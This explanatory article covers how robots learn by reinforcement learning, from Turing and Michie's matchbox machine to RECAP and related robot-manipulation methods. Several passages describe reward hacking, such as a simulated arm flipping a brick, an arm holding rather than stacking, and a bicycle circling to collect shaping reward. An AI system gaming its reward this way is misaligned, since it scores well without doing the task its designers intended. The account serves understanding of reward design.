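# Robots that learn by practice with a reward function: how they learn, how rewards go wrong, and what carries over

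## Learning by practice: robots, rewards and the comparison with children

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by having it attempt a task many times, scoring what it does with numbers, and adjusting it to score higher. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and fit parts together, mostly when the movements are too intricate to write out as a program. Explanations of the method often compare it to a child learning to walk or stack blocks, a comparison that dates back to the first proposals for learning machines. The comparison is only partly accurate, and the differences considerably affect what robots end up doing.

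### One brick on another

A robot arm might have the job of putting a red brick on top of a blue one. Several times a second, its computer reads the camera and joint sensors. The policy, a learned rule that is usually a neural network, turns these readings into an action, such as rotating each joint slightly or closing the gripper. After the arm moves, the reward function, a rule supplied by the engineers, gives a number for the new situation, perhaps 1 if the red brick rests on the blue one and 0 if it does not. This cycle repeats until the arm succeeds, knocks the brick off the table or runs out of time. The whole attempt is called an episode.

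An untrained policy makes the arm flail. Because the policy's choices are partly random, each episode turns out slightly differently, and a few go better than the rest. After each batch of episodes, the training program changes the numbers inside the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely and actions that led to low scores become less likely. Nobody tells the arm which joint it should have turned. The arm then practises again with the changed policy, often for many thousands of episodes.

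The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Engineers often count later rewards for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 for a finished stack adds about 0.61 to the return if it arrives at step 50 and about 0.37 if it arrives at step 100, so training favours the faster stack. Many methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come, which helps them to judge single actions before the episode is over.

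This arithmetic doesn't include the intended task, which is what the engineers want the arm to do. Here, they want it to stack a red brick on a blue one, presumably the right way up. The reward function has to use something a computer can measure, and that measurement rarely matches the intended task exactly. A reward function that stands in for the intended task but matches it imperfectly is called a proxy reward. Suppose the engineers reward the height of the red brick's underside, because a stacked brick sits higher than one on the table. The arm can collect that reward by turning the brick upside down where it lies, as a simulated arm did in an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Scoring well on a proxy reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. It requires no intention to deceive, because training increases whatever reward it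 was set up to increase.

The main alternative to practice is imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. A person might steer the arm through a few hundred successful stacks while the computer records the camera images and joint movements. "You give the robot both the situation and the correct action," the roboticist Changliu Liu explained in Communications of the ACM's *Robot, Teach Thyself*. A robot learning by practice is given the situation and a grade for the action it tries. Practice starts more slowly, because the arm has to stumble on a good action before training can reinforce it. But it needs no demonstrator, and it can find better movements than any a demonstrator would have shown.

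### Turing's child machine and Michie's matchboxes

In the early days of computing, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed educating machines. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he suggested that a human infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", largely random at first, that outside interference resembling education could organise to do useful work. Turing (1950) developed the idea in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. He estimated that sixty workers might need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind by hand. A program for a child's mind might be much simpler, and could then be educated. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, in a sped-up version of evolution.

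Turing wanted part of the education to use reward and punishment, and his rule for them is close to the one in use today. Events shortly before a punishment signal should become unlikely to recur, and events that led up to a reward signal should become more likely to recur. He added that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He tried the method on one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

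Turing also pointed out that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The same limit applies to the brick example. A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of an episode carries at most one bit, so a thousand episodes yield at most a thousand bits, enough to store about 125 letters of plain text. Turing's remedy was a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in some language.

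In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised much the same worry about how little a reward conveys. Sutton replied that the learner can also learn from all its sensations. When the arm nudges a brick and the brick slides, the camera images hold far more than one bit of information about how bricks behave, and a system can learn to predict such consequences whether or not a reward follows. This answers the worry about learning how the world works, but it helps less with learning what the teacher wants, because in the plain version of the loop only the reward carries that information.

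An early machine that worked on this principle had no electronics. In 1961 the AI researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each board position the machine might face. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. The operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and played the move whose bead rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each played bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one extra, and after a loss the played beads stayed out.

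If a box holds two beads of each of three colours, red has a one-in-three chance. If red comes up and the machine wins, the box then has five red beads out of nine, and the chance rises to 56 percent. If the machine loses, the box has one red bead out of five, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The beads are the policy and a game is an episode. In Michie's tournament against the machine, the two were drawing consistently after about twenty games, and a draw is the best possible result against perfect play. A loss takes a bead from every box used in the game, including those where the move was good, a weakness that later methods had to address.

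### What infants do when they learn to walk

For decades, psychologists studied infant walking by having babies cross a mat in a straight line. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) instead filmed infants in free play. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. According to *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012), they covered about 700 metres in that hour while moving for only a third of the time. At that rate, six hours of activity a day would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls, though this estimate extrapolates from play in a room with toys and a caregiver at hand.

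So far the comparison with children holds up well. Infants learn to walk through an enormous number of varied attempts, many of which fail, and the infants who had walked for longer fell less. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on which Adolph also worked, combined infants and robots in a single experiment on how large the penalty for a fall should be. Infants seem to experience almost no penalty. They rarely cry, they are playing again within two seconds, and they do not avoid the place where they fell. Because each baby learns to walk only once, it is impossible to test on babies whether this helps them.

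Researchers used a simulated robot to test how penalties for falling affect learning to walk. They recorded the winding routes of 75 infants at play, grouped them into five kinds, and joined pieces of them into five hour-long courses. A simulated humanoid 57 centimetres tall practised on one of the courses. It earned reward for distance covered towards each of the infants' stopping points, with extra for arriving early and a deduction for overshooting. Each fall lost it 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points, depending on the condition. Across 12,500 separate training runs, the robots with no penalty for falling walked farthest and best. Their advantage was larger on new courses than on the one they had practised.

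The final test of walking quality deducted the standard 5 points from every robot for a fall. Robots whose training reward ignored falls did better on this test, so the best reward for training differed from the measure the researchers used to judge the result. However, falling was a disadvantage in training even without a penalty, because a robot on the ground covers no distance. The robot also started with a hand-built program that let it walk very slowly, and training tuned 24 of that program's settings, which is a much smaller task than an infant's.

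Varied practice seems to matter too. Ossmy and colleagues summarise earlier work in which simulated robots played soccer. Robots trained on infants' meandering paths beat those trained on straight lines, circles and squares.

### Where the comparison breaks

Somebody wrote the reward for the robot in that experiment, whereas the infants had no such reward. Adolph told Popular Science that toddlers are not goal-directed in the way researchers assume. When asked to go from one point to another, they veer off, or stop halfway to pick lint off the carpet. Sutton, in the interview with Patel, called the reward function "arbitrary". He said that for a chess program it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain, to which he would add some reward for understanding one's surroundings better. An animal's pleasures and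 pains are its own, whatever purposes they once served in evolution, but a robot's reward is someone else's attempt to express in numbers what they want, and the numbers may not capture it.

Robots also usually have their task reset between attempts, while a baby who falls gets up from wherever it landed. After a failed stack, a person or an automatic routine usually puts the brick back in its place, and a simulator does so instantly and with no extra work. Without the reset, an arm that had pushed its brick into a corner might spend the rest of the day learning only how to move a brick in a corner. Sutton pointed out the further advantage that engineers can copy what one machine has learned into the next, whereas every child has to learn about the world from the beginning.

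Most robots also break more easily than infants. Infants are short, light and slow, and Ossmy and colleagues estimate that their falls involve about an eighteenth of the energy they would at adult size and speed. In July 2026, Sutton described a "robot kindergarten" project in Beijing that aims to build robots tough enough for months of physical trial and error (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

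In the same interview, Sutton said that a baby works at a toy for as long as it is learning something from it, then gets bored and moves on to the next problem. He thinks current AI does not do this, and he would like to give machines a measure of their own learning progress and use it as an internal reward. The brick-stacking arm has no internal reward of this kind, so it gets no reward for discovering that bricks slide or make a noise unless the discovery happens to lead to a stack.

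Children also understand what people say to them, which is Turing's unemotional channel. A three-year-old told to "put the red one on top" does not need a thousand scored attempts to work out the task.

### Whether children imitate

The sharpest disagreement is about imitation. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." In his view "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation"; the basic processes are prediction and trial and error. His argument is stronger than the flat denial suggests. An infant waving its arms or moving its eyes has no examples to follow. It may want to reproduce a sound it has heard, but hearing the sound doesn't show it how to move its tongue. Sutton has since applied this idea to machines. In a July 2026 talk reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said that a general AI should explore as a baby does,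 with only actions, observations and reward to go on.

Patel, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, replied that nobody can reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so the young have to copy their elders and make small changes. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial and error and said we should look at the first six months of life.

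In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants 12 to 21 days old stuck out their tongues, or opened and closed their mouths, after an adult had done so, as Meltzoff and Williamson recount. Powell and Spelke (2017) cite further work in which infants of three to five months copied a limited range of vocal sounds, and they note that the interpretation of both findings is controversial. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested infants between one and nine weeks old and found no imitation of facial gestures. *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* disputes that result and argues that there is evidence that infants copy tongue protrusion.

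The newborn evidence is therefore too contested to refute Sutton by itself. The case against him is stronger for older children, where he concedes that copying happens and disputes only its importance. Calling copying a small addition is hard to defend if the aim is to explain what children can do by the age of five. His narrower point still holds, because a child who watches someone stack bricks sees the movement from outside and has to find the muscle commands by trying. A robot in imitation learning often receives the commands themselves, which no child gets. A robot that learns only by practice, however, has less information than a child, who can also copy others.

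The comparison with children does not explain the hard parts of how robots learn by practice. It does not explain how a robot gets from random movements to a skill when its only feedback is a number, which may come just once, at the end of an attempt. It also leaves open what the robot learns when that number imperfectly measures what people want, and how much of the skill and the goal it has learned carries over to a brick, table or room that was not part of its practice.

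## How a reward changes what the robot does

Robots learn on the same principle as Michie's matchbox machine, but they face too many situations for each to have its own box. An arm folding a shirt makes thousands of small movements, and its cameras almost never take the same picture twice. Current methods therefore replace the beads with neural networks, some to choose movements and others to estimate how well an attempt is going.

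### From a score to a better policy

After each batch of episodes, the training program uses the recorded images, joint positions, actions and rewards to estimate how well attempts usually go from each situation. It then identifies the actions that led to better results than estimated and changes the policy to make those actions more likely.

If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step onwards is

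Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … up to the end of the episode.

The same situation can lead to many different returns, because the policy's choices are partly random and a dropped shirt never lands the same way twice. The value of a situation sₜ is the average return that follows it under the current policy:

V(sₜ) = E[Rₜ | sₜ]

where E stands for that average. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real robot, so a neural network learns to predict it from recorded situations and the returns that followed them. Engineers who count later rewards for less put the factor γ into both formulas. As Kober, Bagnell and Peters warn in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a low γ produces short-sighted policies that can do badly over a whole task.

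The advantage measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. Over n steps, it is

Aₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

The bracket holds the rewards the robot received in those n steps. The next term is the expected return from the situation it has reached, and the last is the expected return from the situation it was in before it acted.

Suppose that the robot loses one point per step and that the episode ends with no further penalty when it succeeds. If the robot always succeeds eventually, the value is minus the average number of steps it still needs. When an arm is reaching for a shirt, the value is −300. Fifty steps later, the arm holds the shirt by the shoulders and the value is −220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = +30, because the arm got 80 steps closer to the end in 50 steps. If it drops the shirt instead and the value falls to −340, the advantage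 is −50 − 340 + 300 = −90. If the arm kept to its usual pace, the value would be −250 after 50 steps and the advantage would be zero.

The subtraction matters because every return under this reward is negative. Even an excellent episode of 200 steps scores −200. An update that used only the raw returns would lower the probability of every action the robot took, though by slightly less for good actions than for bad ones, and the robot would need many more episodes to learn which were better.

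### Finding the action that deserves the credit

A robot that fails at the end of a long task may have made its mistake much earlier. Engineers call the problem of finding that mistake credit assignment. The American robotics company Physical Intelligence illustrates it with an espresso machine in its announcement *π∗0.6* (2025). If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at the wrong angle, it will struggle later to fit it into the machine.

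Michie's rule would have penalised the robot for pressing down the coffee, even if it did that well. A value function can avoid this. In earlier episodes, a crooked grasp tended to end in fumbling, so the predicted return drops as soon as the camera images show one, and the grasp gets the negative advantage. Later movements are measured against that lower prediction, so if the robot manages to work the crooked portafilter into place, those movements get a positive advantage even though the episode was slow.

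All this depends on the value function being right. If the network can't detect the portafilter's angle in the images, its prediction stays level during the grasp and falls only at the machine, so the failure is attributed to the insertion instead of the grasp. With a larger n, the estimate depends less on the prediction, because more of the sum consists of rewards the robot actually received. But those rewards also reflect luck and later mistakes, so the estimate for any single action is noisier.

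### Valuing actions or adjusting the policy

One family of methods learns a value for each action. The network estimates Q(s, a), the average return if the robot takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. In noughts and crosses, a program could compare the values of at most nine moves and pick the best. A program controlling a robot arm can't compare every action, because each action is a list of continuous numbers, one or more for every joint, and there are infinitely many such lists.

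The other family adjusts the policy directly. If θ stands for the numbers inside the policy network and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability it gives to the action it took, the basic rule, called the policy gradient, is

change in θ ∝ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term with ∇ gives the direction to shift θ to make this action more likely. A positive advantage moves θ that way, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and a large advantage moves it further. Kober and colleagues note that robot learning systems often search for a policy directly like this, whereas much early reinforcement learning research concentrated on value functions. Many current systems combine the two, with one network, the critic, estimating values and another, the actor, using those estimates to improve its actions.

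The choice also affects how much practice the robot needs. The basic policy gradient is "on-policy", meaning it needs fresh episodes from the latest version of the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used refinement, limits how much each update can change the policy, but it still works best on fresh data. "Off-policy" methods can reuse old episodes, including ones in which a human controlled the robot. *WCM* (2026), which trained a real WidowX arm, used off-policy methods because real data is hard to collect and failed attempts can damage the arm's motors.

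### Why random trying rarely finds a long task

None of these updates can strengthen an action the robot has never tried, so training needs exploration, meaning actions that depart from what the policy currently favours. The usual method is to keep the policy's choices partly random. This is enough for nudging a brick, but it almost never completes a long task.

Physical Intelligence's espresso task has about seven stages: pick up the portafilter, grind the coffee into it, press the coffee down, lock the portafilter into the machine, fetch the cup, run the shot and serve it. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for a finished drink, and a flailing arm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through each stage, which is generous. The chance of finishing all seven is one in a hundred trillion. At 200 seconds an attempt, the arm would need about 630 million years on average for its first success.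 Until then every attempt earns the same score, so training can't distinguish a nearly finished espresso from a portafilter on the floor. Engineers can add shaping rewards for partial progress, but these cause other problems.

Curiosity rewards are another remedy. The robot also trains a network to predict what its sensors will show after each action, and it receives extra reward when the prediction is wrong. An arm that has never moved the portafilter predicts badly the first time it does, and the extra reward makes it more likely to move the portafilter again. As the predictions improve, the extra reward shrinks and less familiar actions bring more. The arm therefore tends to try one object on the counter after another, long before it makes a coffee.

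Some things, however, stay unpredictable no matter how long the robot watches them. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a simulated agent that finds a television showing random images and stays in front of it. In a kitchen, spilled coffee beans could cause the same problem. They scatter differently every time, so an arm rewarded for surprise could keep spilling them instead of making espresso. Rewarding the robot for improving its predictions avoids this problem in principle, because predictions of random events don't improve with practice. This is close to the internal reward for learning progress that Sutton would like to give machines. But improvement is harder to measure than error, and a robot may still become very good at predicting things unrelated to making coffee.

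The more common solution for robots that handle objects is to start from human demonstrations. If copying people gives the arm a 90 percent chance of completing each of the seven stages, the arm finishes about 48 percent of its attempts. Training then has plenty of successes and failures to compare.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method starts from demonstrations. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, whose name is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The paper is named after the model they trained, pronounced "pi-star 0.6", which is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Before practising any of the test tasks, the model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations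 on many kinds of robot.

RECAP's reward function is simple enough to apply to almost any task. Each step subtracts 1 point, success adds 0, and failure subtracts a large penalty. A person decides whether the episode succeeded. At 50 steps a second, a successful fold that takes a minute scores about −3,000, and a faster one scores higher. RECAP doesn't discount later rewards, since the penalty for each step already favours speed.

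A second, smaller network serves as the value function. It reads the same images and instruction and predicts the return from that point on. It assigns a probability to each of 201 bins, which represent different returns from −1 to 0 after adjusting for the length of the task. The bins can represent a situation that usually leads to quick success but sometimes to failure, and their average, weighted by probability, gives a single value. The program trains the network on recorded moments, each paired with the bin that contains the actual return.

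The program then calculates an advantage for every recorded action, as in the shirt example, looking 50 steps (one second) ahead. If the advantage is above a nonzero threshold, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they set it so that only about 10 percent did. The +30 in the example would therefore count as positive on some tasks and negative on others.

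The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with its label. When the robot goes to work, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", and the model produces the kind of action that carried this label in training. In probabilities, the change is

π(a | s, positive) = π(a | s) × P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s)

Suppose the robot grasps a sleeve by the cuff 80 percent of the time and by the seam 20 percent. Cuff grasps get the positive label 25 percent of the time, and seam grasps get it 75 percent of the time. Of all grasps, then, 20 percent are positive cuff grasps and 15 percent are positive seam grasps. Given the positive label, the model will therefore choose the seam 15 times out of 35, or 43 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Engineers can increase this shift when the robot runs, but Amin and colleagues found that increasing it too much can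 make the movements overly aggressive.

This calculation does not reinforce a grasp that the robot never tried. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning cloth-folding system that used a similar technique, explains that such methods shift probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration naïve because it relies on randomness in the policy and on people stepping in.

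Human operators watch some of the episodes and take over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP labels every action in such a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, because it assumes that experts make good corrections. Corrections can lead the robot to solutions it would not have found by chance. They also show it how to recover from its own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely do because skilled demonstrators seldom make the same mistakes. Corrections are less useful for making the robot faster, since taking over interrupts the movement and the operator may be no faster than the robot.

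After each round, the program adds the new episodes to the old ones and retrains both networks on all of them. Each retraining starts from the networks as they were before practice on that task, which keeps small errors from building up over the rounds. In the July 2026 conference version, also titled *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a round uses about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

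### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras. They measured the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successful completions per hour and so depends on both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with the same model after it had learned each task from demonstrations but before it practised.

| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
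|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 episodes, no corrections | Throughput up by half; success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 episodes, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 episodes, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
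| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 episodes, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then rose well above its starting point after the second. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90 percent, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

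Practice helps because a robot that only copies people tends to compound its errors. A slightly misplaced gripper puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where its next error is likely to be bigger. The robot's own episodes include these situations. When the researchers left out the episodes the robot had completed by itself, the policy for T-shirts and shorts did worse, so the gain did not come only from demonstrations and corrections.

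How RECAP uses the advantages also matters. On the same laundry data, the researchers tried PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Neither did much better than the policy from before practice. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but was slow, probably because the method largely ignores the worse actions, whereas RECAP learns from them under a negative label. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to obtain from a model that generates movements by gradually refining random noise. It also had to learn from stored episodes, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with a constant supply of new ones.

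Later work suggests that the choice of episodes may matter as much as the learning rule. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), researchers deliberately caused slips and displaced objects, then recorded how to recover. The episodes they collected for RECAP came from the robot's ordinary attempts and contained fewer serious mishaps. They compared the two approaches and concluded that neither had proved better overall. RECAP has since become a standard point of comparison. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), a study with 96 robots, used a version of RECAP that labeled the top 30 percent of actions positive.

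One experiment tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt, which started flat on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often misfolded it. An episode now counted as a success only if the collar ended centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text of the 2025 paper attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, without corrections, but an appendix lists several hundred episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the reward.

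All these tests took place where the robot had practised, so they measure improvement at a familiar job, unlike the company's run of the laundry policy in a new home. Experience from one model's practice can also help train another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reported that a single general model, trained partly on the episodes from RECAP, matched or beat the separate specialists on all four tasks. The general model's training data included notes on how fast and how well each episode had gone, which worked much like the advantage label.

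### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet plug

RECAP retrains a network with billions of parameters after every round. For tasks that fail in the last millimetre, the company developed a faster method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks beside it (*RL Token*; Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). The "token" is a short list of numbers that summarises what the large model has extracted from the camera images. To make sure the summary keeps enough information, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the large model's internal signals from it.

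This method learns a value for each action. The critic estimates Q for a chunk of 10 movements, which take a fifth of a second, and it learns from the target

Q target = rewards during the chunk + γ¹⁰ × Q(next situation, next chunk)

A person gives a reward of 1 when the task succeeds, and every other reward is 0. At first, the critic gives a high value only to the final chunk before a success. It then gives a high value to the chunk that leads to that one, and so on back towards the start. The difficult phases last between 5 and 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 movements. If the critic rates single movements, the value has to pass back through that many steps, but with chunks of 10 movements there are only 25 to 100. Two earlier methods that rate single movements failed to learn to insert an Ethernet plug, and Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large number of steps.

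The actor starts from the movement that the large model proposes. Training changes it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−Q(s, a) + β × (distance between a and the proposed movement)²

The first term favours movements with a high estimated value. The second keeps the robot's actions close to the large model's, and a larger β keeps them closer. Removing the second term reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tested. Without it, the actor has to search through every possible chunk, each made up of 140 numbers, guided only by a critic that is still being trained.

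Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Each task needed between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. Success at the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent, and the robot did the hardest phases of some tasks up to three times as fast. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the trained robot took a median of 66 steps, about 1.3 seconds, to insert the Ethernet plug. The large model by itself took 228 steps, and people operating the robot remotely took 146. Collecting the 15 minutes of data for this task took two hours because of resets and other overhead.

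The robot also found a technique that nobody had demonstrated. The large model would approach the socket, back off, adjust and try again. After practice, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught on the edge, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug. Human operators still had to judge each attempt and decide when the small networks should take over during training, and they could step in with corrections.

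### What the update never consults

Wiggling became more common because it led to the reward sooner. If wiggling also wore out the socket a little each time, the operator would still give a 1 for a successful insertion, the critic would learn the same values, and training would strengthen the wiggle just as much. The calculation doesn't include the condition of the socket unless somebody adds it to the reward.

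The value function, the advantage and the update are calculated only from rewards and predictions of rewards, so, like the return, they don't include the intended task itself. In RECAP, human judges consider several aspects of the result, such as how neat a fold is, but training uses a single judgement of success or failure. If two folds both pass but the sloppier one takes ten seconds less, it earns a higher reward.

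Even when success and failure are judged correctly, the size of the penalty for failure sets a trade-off between speed and reliability that engineers may not notice they are choosing. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and 1,000 points for a failure, and a faster way of locking in the portafilter saves 20 steps but makes failure one percentage point more likely. The faster method gains 20 points and loses about 10 on average from the added risk, so training will favour it. If the penalty is 5,000 points, the added risk loses about 50 points on average, and training will favour the slower method. The robot will learn the trade-off set by the penalty, which may not match a café owner's view of how many spilled coffees faster service is worth.

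These robots also get some information about what people want from demonstrations and corrections. These come from people who know the task, and they contain many things the reward leaves out, such as not banging the cup on the counter. The β term preserves some of this information by keeping the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour, so it is useful beyond its effect on speed. But the robot became faster than people by moving away from what they showed it, and this protection weakens as practice moves it further away.

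In the collar experiment, the robot learned to leave the collar facing up after the researchers made that a condition of success. If they had accepted only shirts with the collar facing down, the same update would have favoured folding them that way.

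## Rewards for partial progress

A robot arm rewarded only for a finished stack of bricks has to complete one by chance before it can learn anything. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) tested this with a simulated arm and two Lego Duplo bricks. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the arm learned to pick a brick up from the table. It also learned to press one brick onto the other if it started with the first brick already in its gripper. But it learned nothing from the same kind of reward when it had to do both in one episode.

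A sparse reward comes only when the robot finishes the task. Shaping rewards add points along the way, for steps such as touching or lifting the brick.

However, these extra points count towards the return like any others. Popov and colleagues warn that shaping rewards typically change which behaviour scores best, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work.

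### Points for reaching, grasping and stacking

The simulated arm was modelled on a real one in DeepMind's laboratory. It had six joints and three fingers, and the policy set the speed of each joint and finger 20 times a second. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy received the exact position and orientation of both bricks, which are readily available in a simulator but which a real robot needs extra equipment to measure.

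Popov and colleagues divided the task into stages and assigned points to each. The arm earned a stage's points at every step it remained in that stage, so a policy that stacked reliably could earn more than 100 points in an episode.

| Situation | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips close around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.0 |
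| Optional distance term: fingers approaching the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Optional distance term: held brick approaching its place on the second brick | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |

The experiment compared four versions of the reward, with ten training runs for each. With points only for the finished stack, the arm made no progress. When points for grasping were added, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. When points for reaching were added as well, it learned to grasp much sooner, but never got further than grasping. Only the version with the distance terms taught it the whole task.

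That version needed fewer than 10 million steps of practice, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 real robots. In a test with 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5 percent of the time. The policies for the two halves of the task succeeded 99.2 percent of the time at grasping and 98.2 percent at stacking a brick already in the gripper.

### How the arm earned points without stacking

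Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The reward for lifting the brick is the same however the arm holds it. For example, a grip with a finger under the brick would earn as much as a grip from above, but the finger would be in the way when the arm tried to press the bricks together.

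In another case, the arm flipped the brick over. The reward for grasping was a fixed amount that the arm received once the brick was more than 3 centimetres up. The designers assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, and turning the brick upside down raised that face above the threshold. Popular accounts often say that the arm was rewarded for the height of the bottom face, which wrongly suggests that a higher face earned more.

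Because the reward was a fixed amount, flipping the brick earned as much as grasping it properly, and flipping was easier. If the reward had grown with height, the arm could have earned more by lifting the brick as high as it could reach.

In the third failure, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it. To stack the brick, it had to let go, which ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

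The following numbers are an illustration, not figures from the study. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 90 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns

0.25 × 90 = 22.5 points.

If the robot tries to stack, it goes 10 steps without reward. With probability p it succeeds and earns 1 point in each of the remaining 80 steps. Otherwise it drops the brick and earns nothing more. The attempt is worth 80p points on average, which is more than 22.5 only if p is greater than about 0.28.

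An arm that has just learned to grasp might succeed in 5 percent of its attempts to stack. An attempt then earns 4 points on average, less than the arm would earn by holding on, so training makes attempts rarer and the arm has little chance to improve. An arm that succeeded 95 percent of the time would average 76 points, more than three times what it would earn by holding on. Stacking is still the best policy under this reward, but training may never reach it.

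The same arithmetic may explain why the distance terms helped. They reward the arm for carrying the brick to where it belongs. Holding it there earns nearly 0.5 points per step, or about 45 points over 90 steps, so the arm loses more reward by letting go. But an attempt from directly above the other brick is short and likely to succeed, and small random movements may be enough to complete it.

Holding on would be a worse problem if the episode ended as soon as the bricks were stacked. The arm would then earn one point for stacking and 22.5 for holding on, so holding on would be the best policy even for an arm that never missed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and delay completion. A one-time bonus avoids this, though it can still change the robot's preferred route. For example, an arm with a one-time bonus for grasping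 might pick up a part that it could have pushed into place more quickly.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A well-known case from the 1990s had a different fault. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Random steering almost never takes a bicycle to a distant place, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. They report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

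Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1 kilometre away, with no penalty for moving away. A lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres farther away, so each lap earns about 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points in total, while 17 laps earn about 1,020, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more. Riding in circles of a suitable size is also very stable, which made it easier to learn than riding to the goal.

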